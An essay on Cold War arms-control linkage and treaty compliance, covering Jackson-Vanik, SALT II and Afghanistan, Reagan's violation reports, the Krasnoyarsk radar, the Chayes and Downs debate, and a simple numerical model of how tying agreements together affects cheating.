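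Threatening the penalty seems to have worked better than imposing it. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Kissinger tried to negotiate further increases in private. But in October 1974 Jackson told reporters he expected 60,000 exit visas a year, and the Soviet government denied promising anything of the kind. It rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, soon after the amendment became law, and only about 13,000 Jews left that year.

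Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, with the amendment still in force, and fell sharply after the invasion of Afghanistan. It followed the general state of relations more closely than the law. Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians had become free to leave. A penalty that stays in place after the other side complies gives it little reason to comply, and a president can reverse his own decision much more easily than he can get a law repealed.

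### Angola and Ethiopia

Kissinger tried a more direct exchange in January 1976. Cuban troops with Soviet support were winning a civil war in Angola, and he went to Moscow hoping to trade progress on SALT for their withdrawal. Brezhnev told a reporter that he had no questions about Angola, because it was not his country. The US Senate had just voted to cut off aid to the Cubans' opponents. Kissinger later said he had known he "had no bargaining cards", according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' special newsletter *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It From Detente?* (1978). He still had SALT to offer, but he evidently did not think Brezhnev would give up Angola for it.

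President Carter, who took office a year later, wanted to keep arms control separate from other disputes. When he wrote to the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, his administration said human rights had nothing to do with SALT, but Moscow insisted they were connected. Soviet and Cuban intervention in Ethiopia made Carter's position harder to maintain. Somalia had invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in July 1977, and by March 1978 Soviet weapons and about 15,000 Cuban troops had helped the Ethiopians drive the Somalis out.

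According to the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance argued that a SALT agreement mattered far more than American frustration over Soviet forces in Africa. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski feared that Moscow would become bolder if it faced no consequences for intervening there.

Brzezinski explained his position to Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* in March 1978. He thought Soviet leaders wanted stable relations with the United States where this suited them and the freedom to use force elsewhere. If they could have both, he wrote, they had no incentive to restrain themselves. He suggested suspending some joint programmes, starting with space, and cooperating more with China, but he did not propose stopping the SALT talks. He thought linkage already existed, because a Soviet success would strengthen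 the American right and make any SALT agreement harder to negotiate. Carter wrote on the memorandum, "I'm concerned, but we mustn't overreact."

Brzezinski also wanted to move an aircraft carrier into the area. He wrote that if the Ethiopians then stopped at the Somali border, the United States could later claim that its presence and resolution had been the reason. Carter did not send the carrier, and the Ethiopians stopped at the border anyway. If he had sent it, people might still cite the case as a success for American pressure.

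In a speech on 17 March Carter offered the Soviet Union cooperation, but warned that American public support for cooperation would erode unless Moscow showed restraint in its missile programmes and in other countries' wars. The warning had no visible effect. Earlier that month Dobrynin had told Brzezinski that Cuba was a sovereign country and that Soviet forces were in Ethiopia because Ethiopia had been attacked and had asked for help.

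### The case against linkage, and the case for it

In April 1978 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group of about 7,000 members that lobbied Congress, asked Carter to stop linking SALT to Soviet conduct in Ethiopia. It thought the threat to give up SALT was not credible, because both countries wanted SALT and giving it up would punish the United States as well. It also thought a government made such threats only when it had no direct answer to what its rival was doing.

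FAS also thought that linkage was self-fulfilling, because senators would withhold their votes over Ethiopia if the president kept predicting that they would. Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, had made a similar point in March, writing that a government could not treat the political atmosphere as outside its control when its own policy helped to create it. He added that détente, the relaxation of tension between the two countries, had begun while the Vietnam War was fully under way.

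FAS proposed breaking a different link, between SALT and détente. Soviet leaders hoped that a treaty would also bring them goodwill and better overall relations. Carter could withhold these by seeking ratification in a businesslike way, with no summit and no public embraces. This threat would be credible because the United States would give up nothing it wanted by carrying it out. The approach might also win over some conservatives, who often worried less about the details of the treaty than about the friendlier policy they expected to follow it.

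SALT's critics thought that separating arms talks from Soviet conduct elsewhere suited Moscow too well. *The Decline of Arms Control*, an undergraduate thesis (Pietrzyk, 1986), describes the Soviet idea of "peaceful coexistence", under which the struggle with the United States would naturally continue during arms control. Daniel Graham, a retired general, told senators that a growing Soviet advantage in nuclear weapons would deter the United States from resisting Soviet moves elsewhere. He saw the treaty and Soviet conduct in Africa as parts of the same problem.

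The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that linkage was supposed to be good when Kissinger used trade to encourage Soviet cooperation, but bad when critics wanted ratification to depend on Soviet behaviour. She had a point, but her comparison does not settle whether SALT was a suitable reward. The United States could withhold trade credits without much harm to its own security, whereas the treaty limited the Soviet missiles aimed at the United States.

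### From the Vienna summit to Afghanistan

The Soviet Union tried linkage too. When Carter announced in December 1978 that he would recognise communist China, Moscow showed its displeasure by postponing the summit at which he and Brezhnev were to sign SALT II. According to the historian Matthew Oyos, Carter lost three or four months that he needed to get the treaty through the Senate. The delay did not change American policy on China.

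Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979 and kissed each other on the cheeks in front of the cameras, so nobody tested the cool ratification that FAS had recommended. NZPA-Reuter's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reported that several leading senators had called the outcome uncertain in May. Many critics also objected to the treaty itself, especially its verification provisions and the improvements it allowed in Soviet missiles. These objections had nothing to do with Ethiopia, so FAS was only partly right to call the Senate difficulties self-fulfilling.

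At the end of August Senator Frank Church announced that a Soviet combat brigade of two or three thousand men was stationed in Cuba. Church chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and supported SALT, but he faced a difficult election. He postponed the committee's hearings and said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. Moscow refused to move the brigade. Officials then realised that Soviet troops had probably been in Cuba since 1962, and on 1 October Carter announced extra surveillance of the island and asked the Senate to go ahead. The affair delayed the treaty by several weeks, although the troops broke no arms-control agreement.

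The committee approved SALT II by nine votes to six in November. Nineteen senators signed a letter in December listing serious concerns, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan late that month. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to delay the debate, and Byrd agreed, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. Carter chose a delay because he no longer expected the necessary two-thirds majority but did not want to admit defeat by withdrawing the treaty in an election year, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Delay on SALT* explained. He also restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

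None of these measures got Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989. Even before the invasion, the threat of losing the treaty may have had little effect. It could restrain Soviet leaders only if they expected to get the treaty by behaving well, and after the autumn of 1979 they had good reason to doubt that.

Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay "buried in the sands of the Ogaden", meaning that American weakness over Ethiopia had led to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion fits his warning that Moscow would grow bolder. But Soviet leaders were trying to keep control of a collapsing communist government on their border, and a firmer American response in Africa might not have stopped them. Oyos concludes that linkage in the Carter years "produced few identifiable benefits" and mainly slowed arms control down. Neither government was willing to sacrifice important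 interests for SALT, and each expected the talks to continue whatever else happened.

### Observing a treaty that nobody had ratified

Both governments nevertheless kept most of SALT II's limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. They had done something similar when the interim agreement of 1972 expired in October 1977, and each said it would continue to respect the limits during the talks. They also had a legal reason for restraint, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before ratification, unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. Carter avoided making that clear by asking for a delay instead of withdrawing the treaty.

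Complying with SALT II's limits was fairly easy because they let both countries carry out most of the modernisation they had planned. Each could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and if either had gone far beyond the limits, the other could have done the same. Oyos credits the treaty's ceilings and verification rules with helping military planners on each side learn what the other had while relations were getting worse.

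The delay therefore did less damage than it might have, but it also punished Moscow very little. Carter had linked ratification to Afghanistan while keeping the limits themselves out of the dispute, much as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended New START over Ukraine but promised to respect the caps. This approach did not preserve the cuts that SALT II required. The treaty would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500, and without ratification it never scrapped the extra 250.

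## 1981 to 1991: Reagan's answers to Soviet violations

Ronald Reagan thought SALT II was fatally flawed and did not seek its ratification, but in 1982 he decided to observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Within two years he was accusing Moscow of breaking SALT II and several other agreements. Carter and his critics had argued over Soviet conduct in Africa and Afghanistan, which no arms agreement covered, whereas Reagan had to decide how to respond to breaches of the agreements themselves.

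### Complaints in private

The two governments could take such complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which they had created in the ABM Treaty of 1972. American and Soviet delegations met there privately in Geneva. Each side could ask about any apparent breach and volunteer information to clear up doubts. The commission had no inspectors or judges, and it could settle a complaint only if both governments agreed.

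In 1976 the Standing Consultative Commission resolved a real breach of the first SALT agreement. The agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers, and it had not dismantled 41 of them on time. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study, describes how Soviet delegates admitted the delay before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until they had. The State Department later reported that they kept both promises. The remedy fitted the breach because the Soviet Union could not bring new submarine missiles into service until it had dismantled the old launchers.

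Other complaints turned out to be false alarms. In 1975 American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was using lasers to blind their satellites. According to *Getting Ready for SALT*, a set of speech notes from the SALT II debate, the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. In 1973 American intelligence found about 150 unexplained silos at Soviet missile fields. After several years of discussion, American officials accepted that they were launch control posts, which the agreement allowed. A public accusation in either case would have embarrassed the United States.

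Critics thought the commission was too lenient. The Heritage Foundation complained that the commission had tolerated "minor procedural discrepancies" in the dismantling, which might encourage Moscow to try for more. It also objected to a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the missile it replaced. The SALT agreement forbade converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy". The agreement did limit increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 per cent, but a silo that grows by 15 per cent in both depth and diameter has about 1.5 times its old volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15), so the SS-19 broke no rule. Tougher American delegates could not have changed that, and the two governments dealt with the problem by defining the difference between light and heavy missiles in SALT II.

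### The public reports

The Reagan administration made less use of the SCC. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that it played down the SCC throughout Reagan's first term, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion there harder. Congress wanted a public accounting and required the president to report on Soviet compliance. Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984. It covered seven issues, graded as follows in the summary published by the Reagan Library (1984).

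| Finding | Soviet conduct | What the Soviet Union had promised |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Keeping a biological weapons programme, and helping to use toxins and chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Binding treaties and customary law |
| Violation | Giving too little notice of a large military exercise in 1981 | A political commitment, the Helsinki Final Act |
| Violation | Encrypting the radio signals from missile tests so that the United States could not check them | SALT II, signed but not ratified |
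| Almost certain violation | Building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia | A binding treaty, the ABM Treaty |
| Probable violation | Testing a second new type of long-range missile | SALT II |
| Probable violation | Deploying the SS-16, a missile that SALT II banned | SALT II |
| Likely violation | Testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, signed but not ratified |

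The grades measured confidence in the evidence, not how dangerous the conduct was. For each of the last three issues, the summary called the evidence "ambiguous" or "somewhat ambiguous" but still found a probable or likely violation. Later reports sometimes found only that the evidence was ambiguous, as in February 1985 on the charge that the Soviet Union was developing mobile missile defences.

Reagan's covering letter was less cautious than the summary. He told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating a SALT II rule on missile modernisation. The summary said only that the second missile would break a different rule if one accepted the Soviet claim that it was not a new type. This conclusion was based on the one test for which there were data.

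The charge about nuclear tests was among the weakest. American scientists estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves. This magnitude typically rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, but it also depends on the rock. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site carries the waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the United States had worked out its scale. If the scientists' correction for this difference was too small by 0.35 units of magnitude, they would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10<sup>0.35/0.75</sup>, or about 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 440.

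Senators had already argued over whether Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the intelligence committee, described the dispute in an article preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). James McClure counted at least 15 Soviet tests that had probably exceeded the limit. Joseph Biden cited two geophysicists who attributed the high estimates to a badly calibrated curve. Wallop replied that government scientists had already adopted a more generous scale because they disliked the old one's results, and that a few tests still exceeded the limit. But the treaty's signatories had agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended excesses a year, so a few high estimates were weak evidence of a violation. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with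 the limit.

Other charges stood up much better. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons programme. By publishing strong and weak charges together, Reagan made it easier for sceptics to dismiss them all. He made matters worse in October 1984 by forwarding an advisory committee's report, though he did not endorse it. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the committee accused Moscow of sending aircraft carriers through the Turkish straits in breach of a 1936 convention that the United States had never signed. The Federation of American Scientists said that anyone could find suspicious activities under a complicated treaty, and the Soviet Union responded with accusations of its own.

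Wallop thought both senators had missed the main problem. American officials, he wrote, kept arguing over definitions while the Soviet Union built more missiles, and they had come to care more about the arms-control process than its results. He drew on Iklé's argument that a democratic leader who announces a violation must propose an answer to it, and so has a reason not to look too closely for violations. Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, sent Reagan Wallop's article in October 1983. Three months later Reagan announced the violations, but he still had no answer to them.

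### Staying within SALT II

Reagan had to choose a response to Soviet violations in 1985, when the navy was about to send a new Trident submarine, the *Alaska*, to sea. SALT II allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The United States had 1,190, and the *Alaska* carried 24 more. On 10 June Reagan announced that he would dismantle an older Poseidon submarine with 16 launchers, which brought the total to 1,198.

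On the same day, Reagan told the Defense Department to look for ways to speed up or expand the American nuclear programme as a "proportionate response" to violations that Moscow failed to correct. The National Institute for Public Policy describes two studies that followed. Senior officials considered new warheads that could evade defences, continued work on missile defence, and an end to the SALT II limits. The institute found no evidence that they considered economic sanctions.

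Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to abandon the limits. They thought the United States was keeping to a treaty that the Soviet Union was breaking, and that would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. In his report to Congress that December, Reagan argued that even a violation of little military importance mattered, because it could become a precedent for a more threatening one if the United States left it unanswered.

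The State Department and majorities in both houses of Congress wanted to keep the limits. Their best argument was that without them the Soviet Union could add warheads quickly, because it was already producing several types of missile. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this was why the United States was complying, and thought it dangerous to put the treaty at risk by charging violations. Leaving would also not change the Soviet conduct, since deploying another bomber would not help the United States read encrypted test signals.

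In December 1985 the White House said it would keep to the treaty's limits after it expired, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported. But another Trident submarine, the *Nevada*, was due to begin sea trials the next year, so Reagan would have to decide again whether to keep to the limits.

### The 131st bomber

On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that he would retire two more Poseidon submarines when the *Nevada* went to sea, because they were too expensive to keep. Retiring them would hold the United States within the SALT II limits for a few more months, but he would base future decisions about American forces on the Soviet threat and not on SALT II. He also ordered faster work on a new cruise missile and a study of further land-based missiles. He promised not to deploy more launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, unless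 the threat changed significantly, and said he would take account of any constructive Soviet steps.

The two retirements brought the number of multiple-warhead launchers back to 1,190. SALT II also set a combined limit of 1,320 on these launchers and on bombers with long-range cruise missiles, so the United States could have 130 such bombers. The air force exceeded the limit when it put the 131st into service on 28 November 1986.

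The House of Representatives had tried to prevent this by voting in August to forbid spending on weapons that exceeded the main SALT II limits. Its leaders gave up the provision in October to avoid weakening Reagan before he met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik.

One extra bomber made no military difference, and the Soviet government said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Neither side began the rapid build-up that supporters of the treaty had feared. But the decision won no Soviet concessions. Reagan was responding to breaches of both SALT II (internal linkage) and other agreements (outward linkage). He never specified which violations Moscow would have to correct to bring the limits back, whereas in 1976 the Soviet delegates had known exactly what they had to dismantle and by what date.

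### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The US government was much more specific about the radar. American intelligence discovered it in July 1983, probably at least a year after construction began. The delay was embarrassing because the receiver building alone was eventually about 80 metres high and 150 metres long.

The ABM Treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles, or preparing a base for such a defence. A country might build interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, but to track incoming warheads it would also need large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. These radars took five to seven years to build, and satellites could easily detect them. Negotiators therefore restricted the radars, so that each side would have years of warning if the other began to prepare a national defence.

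Both countries also needed large radars to warn of an attack. Article VI let them build new ones, but only on the edge of their territory and facing outward. A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them to targets deep inside the country. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which lay to the south, and it faced north-east across Siberia.

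The treaty allowed radars for tracking objects in space to be built anywhere. In 1983 Soviet delegates in the SCC said that this radar was for that purpose, and that nobody could judge whether it was until it was working. But the radar pointed towards the horizon, while one for tracking satellites would have pointed upwards. Podvig and Woolf report that the Soviet delegates later had to concede in the commission that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space.

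Former Soviet officials attribute the choice of Krasnoyarsk to cost. The Soviet warning network had a gap to the north-east, and a radar at a legal site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have required expensive construction on permafrost. They say the government knew that Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected the Americans to treat it as a technicality. American officials agreed that the radar was a violation but disagreed about how much it mattered. The CIA judged in 1986 that its main purpose was to detect and track ballistic missiles. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing a national missile defence. Podvig and Woolf consider it unsuitable for that, and conclude that the United States did not need a military response to offset the Soviet gain.

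The radar, an obvious Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty, also helped Reagan answer those who accused him of undermining the treaty. In March 1983 he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a defence of the whole country, which the treaty prohibited the United States from deploying.

Soviet officials knew that their case was weak. Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked on arms control for the Communist Party leadership, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. But the government tried to get something in return for giving up the radar.

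| Date | Soviet offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | The United States stops work on its own radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England |
| May to September 1988 | Remove the radar's equipment but keep the buildings | Both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space centre | American scientists come to discuss the plan |
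| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar | None |

Podvig and Woolf say the Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some technical merit, because neither site was on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars that the treaty had allowed from the start. It rejected every Soviet offer before the last and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle its own radar.

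In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the site. They agreed that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, but doubted that it could direct a missile defence and thought it was too far from completion to count as a violation yet. Accepting the last argument would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to catch such a radar years before it could work. The Soviet government stopped construction in October.

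### INF goes ahead and START waits

Reagan told Congress in March 1987 that Soviet compliance with past commitments was "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements". He and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December that year, although the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, Senator Steve Symms proposed in 1988 that the treaty wait until the president had certified full Soviet compliance with all other arms agreements, but Reagan opposed him and the Senate voted the proposal down.

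Reagan was going back on his own condition, but he had good reasons. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it included inspections that no earlier agreement had. Refusing to sign in order to punish Moscow would have let it keep the missiles he most wanted to remove. Russia's breach of the same treaty decades later does not change that calculation, since those missiles were gone by 1991.

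Reagan was firmer about START, a treaty still being negotiated to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the United States declared that it could not conclude START or an agreement on space weapons while the radar existed. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 313* (1988) also instructed the American delegation to get a smaller violation corrected. The Soviet Union had moved parts of a missile-defence radar system to Gomel, where the ABM Treaty did not allow them.

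The administration also considered the more serious step of declaring the radar a material breach, which under the law of treaties would entitle the United States to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. Powell told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that his advisers were split. Officials in the defence secretary's office were in favour because they wanted the option of leaving the treaty soon afterwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department were opposed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they argued that the United States had no project ready that the treaty prevented, while the Soviet Union could build a nationwide missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended.

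Reagan never made the declaration. Instead he warned that the radar would "continue to raise the issues of material breach and proportionate responses" until Moscow resolved the matter. This kept the threat available and preserved a treaty that restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States.

### Why Gorbachev gave up the radar

Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation of the ABM Treaty. He claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth from the military. This is hard to believe, because Shevardnadze had signed a paper on the dispute in November 1987.

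That paper, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, is useful evidence about the effect of American pressure. The Soviet leaders noted that Washington would accept only dismantling, and listed what they might offer instead. As a last resort, they would remove the equipment in exchange for a ten-year promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. They were prepared to offer more only if smaller offers failed, and the Americans kept refusing.

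The link to START gave Moscow another reason to settle. American officials reportedly said they would struggle to get the Senate's consent to START if the radar remained, and Soviet leaders had seen what happened to SALT II. In New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Christopher Ford, a State Department official, credits American pressure and quotes the government's claim in 1990 that its "uncompromising demand" was producing results. Stefanovich (2020) thinks a main Soviet motive was to keep the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty, which would have cleared the way for SDI. If so, Moscow was responding at least partly to the possible loss of the treaty it had broken, and the link to START mattered less.

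But the United States had been demanding a correction since 1983, and little happened until Gorbachev changed Soviet policy in general. He wanted to cut military spending and bring the armed forces under closer political control. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. In September 1989 his government stopped making START conditional on an agreement about missile defence. While making concessions like these, he could easily give up an unfinished radar of doubtful value.

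Gorbachev's policy probably made the Soviet Union willing to settle, and American pressure shaped the terms. Moscow had already stopped construction in 1987, but without the link to START it might have left the empty buildings standing. The same link would probably have achieved little with Brezhnev, who had let SALT II wait while his troops stayed in Afghanistan. It also helped that the demand was clear, the Americans could check the result by satellite, and both governments wanted START.

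The United States relaxed its terms once the Soviet Union had admitted the violation. In 1988 it had wanted even the Krasnoyarsk radar's foundations blown up, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. By February 1990 it would let the foundations remain, and Bush had privately decided not to delay START if the demolition was making reasonable progress. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed the equipment at Gomel. Demolition at Krasnoyarsk went more slowly than Washington had hoped, but Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. In April 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left of the radar into a furniture factory.

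## The 1990s dispute over compliance, with a worked model

After the Cold War, American scholars argued over why states keep treaties, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was one of their examples. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought the radar showed that persuasion could work, because Washington had kept rejecting Soviet explanations until Moscow had to choose between obeying the ABM Treaty and openly flouting it. They gave less weight to the link with future arms agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that treaties requiring large sacrifices usually need the threat of a penalty.

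### Managing violations

Chayes and Chayes thought governments normally mean to keep their treaties. Officials have no time to weigh the pros and cons of every obligation again, so they follow the rule. States also help write the treaties they sign, and rarely agree to something that clearly harms them. Most officials feel bound by law and expect others to feel the same. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence without an ABM Treaty in place, the United States would have responded with a defence or another weapon of its own, but if the Soviet Union had built the same defence in breach of the treaty, American anger would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

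On this view, most violations have innocent or half-innocent causes. The wording may be ambiguous. The first SALT agreement banned deliberate concealment from satellites, but in the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them. A state may also lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Some promises, such as a promise to change how an industry works, also take years to carry out.

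Punishment does little to address any of these causes. Chayes and Chayes preferred to clarify the rules, give technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others. If a state still did not comply, the others should keep asking it to justify its conduct until it had no reasons left to give, which they called "jawboning". They would have reserved coercion for flagrant cases.

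They also did not expect perfect compliance. American police often ignore drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour, and treaty members can likewise tolerate small breaches that do not threaten the main bargain. They thought the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty because the radar did not undermine that bargain.

There is little evidence for this view. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assumed good faith because that assumption helps people who design treaties. But a government that has just discovered a violation needs to know whether this particular violator is acting in good faith.

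They were also too generous to the Soviet Union. They wrote that the violations Washington alleged every year were all debatable, apart from the radar. Yet neither clearer wording nor technical assistance would have ended the secret biological weapons programme that Yeltsin had admitted the year before.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare. But they argued that this doesn't show punishment is unimportant, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compared these states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

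They measured the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II was shallow by this standard. It required some cuts in launchers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat on these limits.

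The model shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them, and each threatens to restore its tariff if the other cheats. Threatening to restore it for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent. But even threatening to restore it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

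The penalty does not have to appear in the treaty or concern the same subject. Downs and colleagues mention linkage "during the Kissinger years" as one way to impose it. Like Iklé, they compare the penalty with the violator's gain, and they add that it need not match the harm to the victim. Under the law on countermeasures, however, the response is measured against the injury, so a small injury could justify only a small countermeasure, even if the violator had gained a great deal.

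Downs and colleagues took their evidence from treaties that required more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was one of the most ambitious arms agreements, and its members broke it repeatedly. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each close to 36,000 tons when the limit for such ships was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its declared size by 20 per cent. Downs and colleagues also count the battleship *Yamato* as a violation, but this is a mistake, because Japan had left the treaty before it began building the ship.

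Trade provides better evidence. Under the postwar trade agreement, GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed to liberalise trade much further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, in which a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs reported on 50 environmental agreements that he and two colleagues had scored for depth and enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague ones, and ten specified a sanction, a fine or enforcement in domestic courts. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, so deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement. But Downs called his measure of depth crude. It counted how much behaviour had changed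 since each agreement, including changes that would have happened anyway. The correlation also cannot show whether penalties made deep cooperation possible or whether states that already wanted to cooperate were more willing to accept penalties.

Both schools cited oil tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limits because nobody was watching. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that an inspector could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues replied that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Detection became easier and the penalty became heavier at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

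The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both required deep cuts and neither contained formal penalties. They conceded that such agreements exist, but suggested that these two might be shallower than they looked, because political change in Moscow had already reduced Soviet interest in the weapons. That is plausible, given Gorbachev's policies at the time. But if any successful deep treaty can be reclassified as shallow afterwards, their theory becomes difficult to disprove. They also acknowledged that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

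Downs also pointed out that a penalty that works is seldom used, because it deters the violation. Neither school can therefore use the rarity of punishment to show that penalties work or that they are useless.

Arms-control disputes include both kinds of case. The 1976 consultations over late dismantling succeeded because Moscow was willing to complete it, and penalties would have added little. But some ambiguity is deliberate, as when Soviet negotiators refused to define a "heavy" missile, and discussion is unlikely to resolve it. Relying on persuasion alone also becomes riskier as a state has to give up more.

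### Why tying two agreements together can help

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how linkage can supply a missing penalty. Two identical states each gain *c* in every period that an agreement lasts, and either can gain an extra *g* by cheating once. The other state always detects the cheating by the end of the period and then ends the agreement permanently.

Let *x* be the discount factor, meaning how much a benefit in the next period is worth today. If *x* is 0.8, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.8 if it comes next period and 0.64 if it comes the period after. A state that cheats loses *c* in every later period, and the value of that loss today is

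*c* × (*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> + *x*<sup>3</sup> + …) = *c* × *x*/(1 − *x*).

The state complies if *g* is no larger than this. With *x* at 0.8, the multiplier *x*/(1 − *x*) is 4, so a state that cheats loses four times the gain per period.

Suppose that agreement A limits a weapon both states badly want and agreement B covers trade.

| | Gain per period (*c*) | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Loss from cheating (4 × *c*) | Does it hold? |
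|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 10 | 8 | No |
| B alone | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| A and B tied together | 5 | 14 | 20 | Yes |

Agreement A fails on its own because a state gains 10 by cheating and loses only 8. Agreement B holds on its own because a state would gain 4 by cheating and lose 12. If the states agree that cheating on either agreement ends both, a state that cheats on one has no reason to comply with the other. It would therefore cheat on both at once, gaining 14 and losing 20. Since that is a net loss, neither state cheats, and A holds along with B.

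Economists know this effect from companies that compete in several markets. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when such contact helps companies keep prices high. A company may resist undercutting its rivals in one market because it fears a price war in all of them. This works only if the threatened punishment in some markets is larger than needed to prevent undercutting there. Two copies of agreement A would still fail when tied together, since cheating on both would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 16.

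Linkage can also destroy an agreement that would hold on its own. If a state gained 11 instead of 4 by cheating on trade, agreement B would still hold alone, because the state would lose 12. But if B were tied to A, a state that cheated on both would gain 21 and lose 20, so both agreements would fail.

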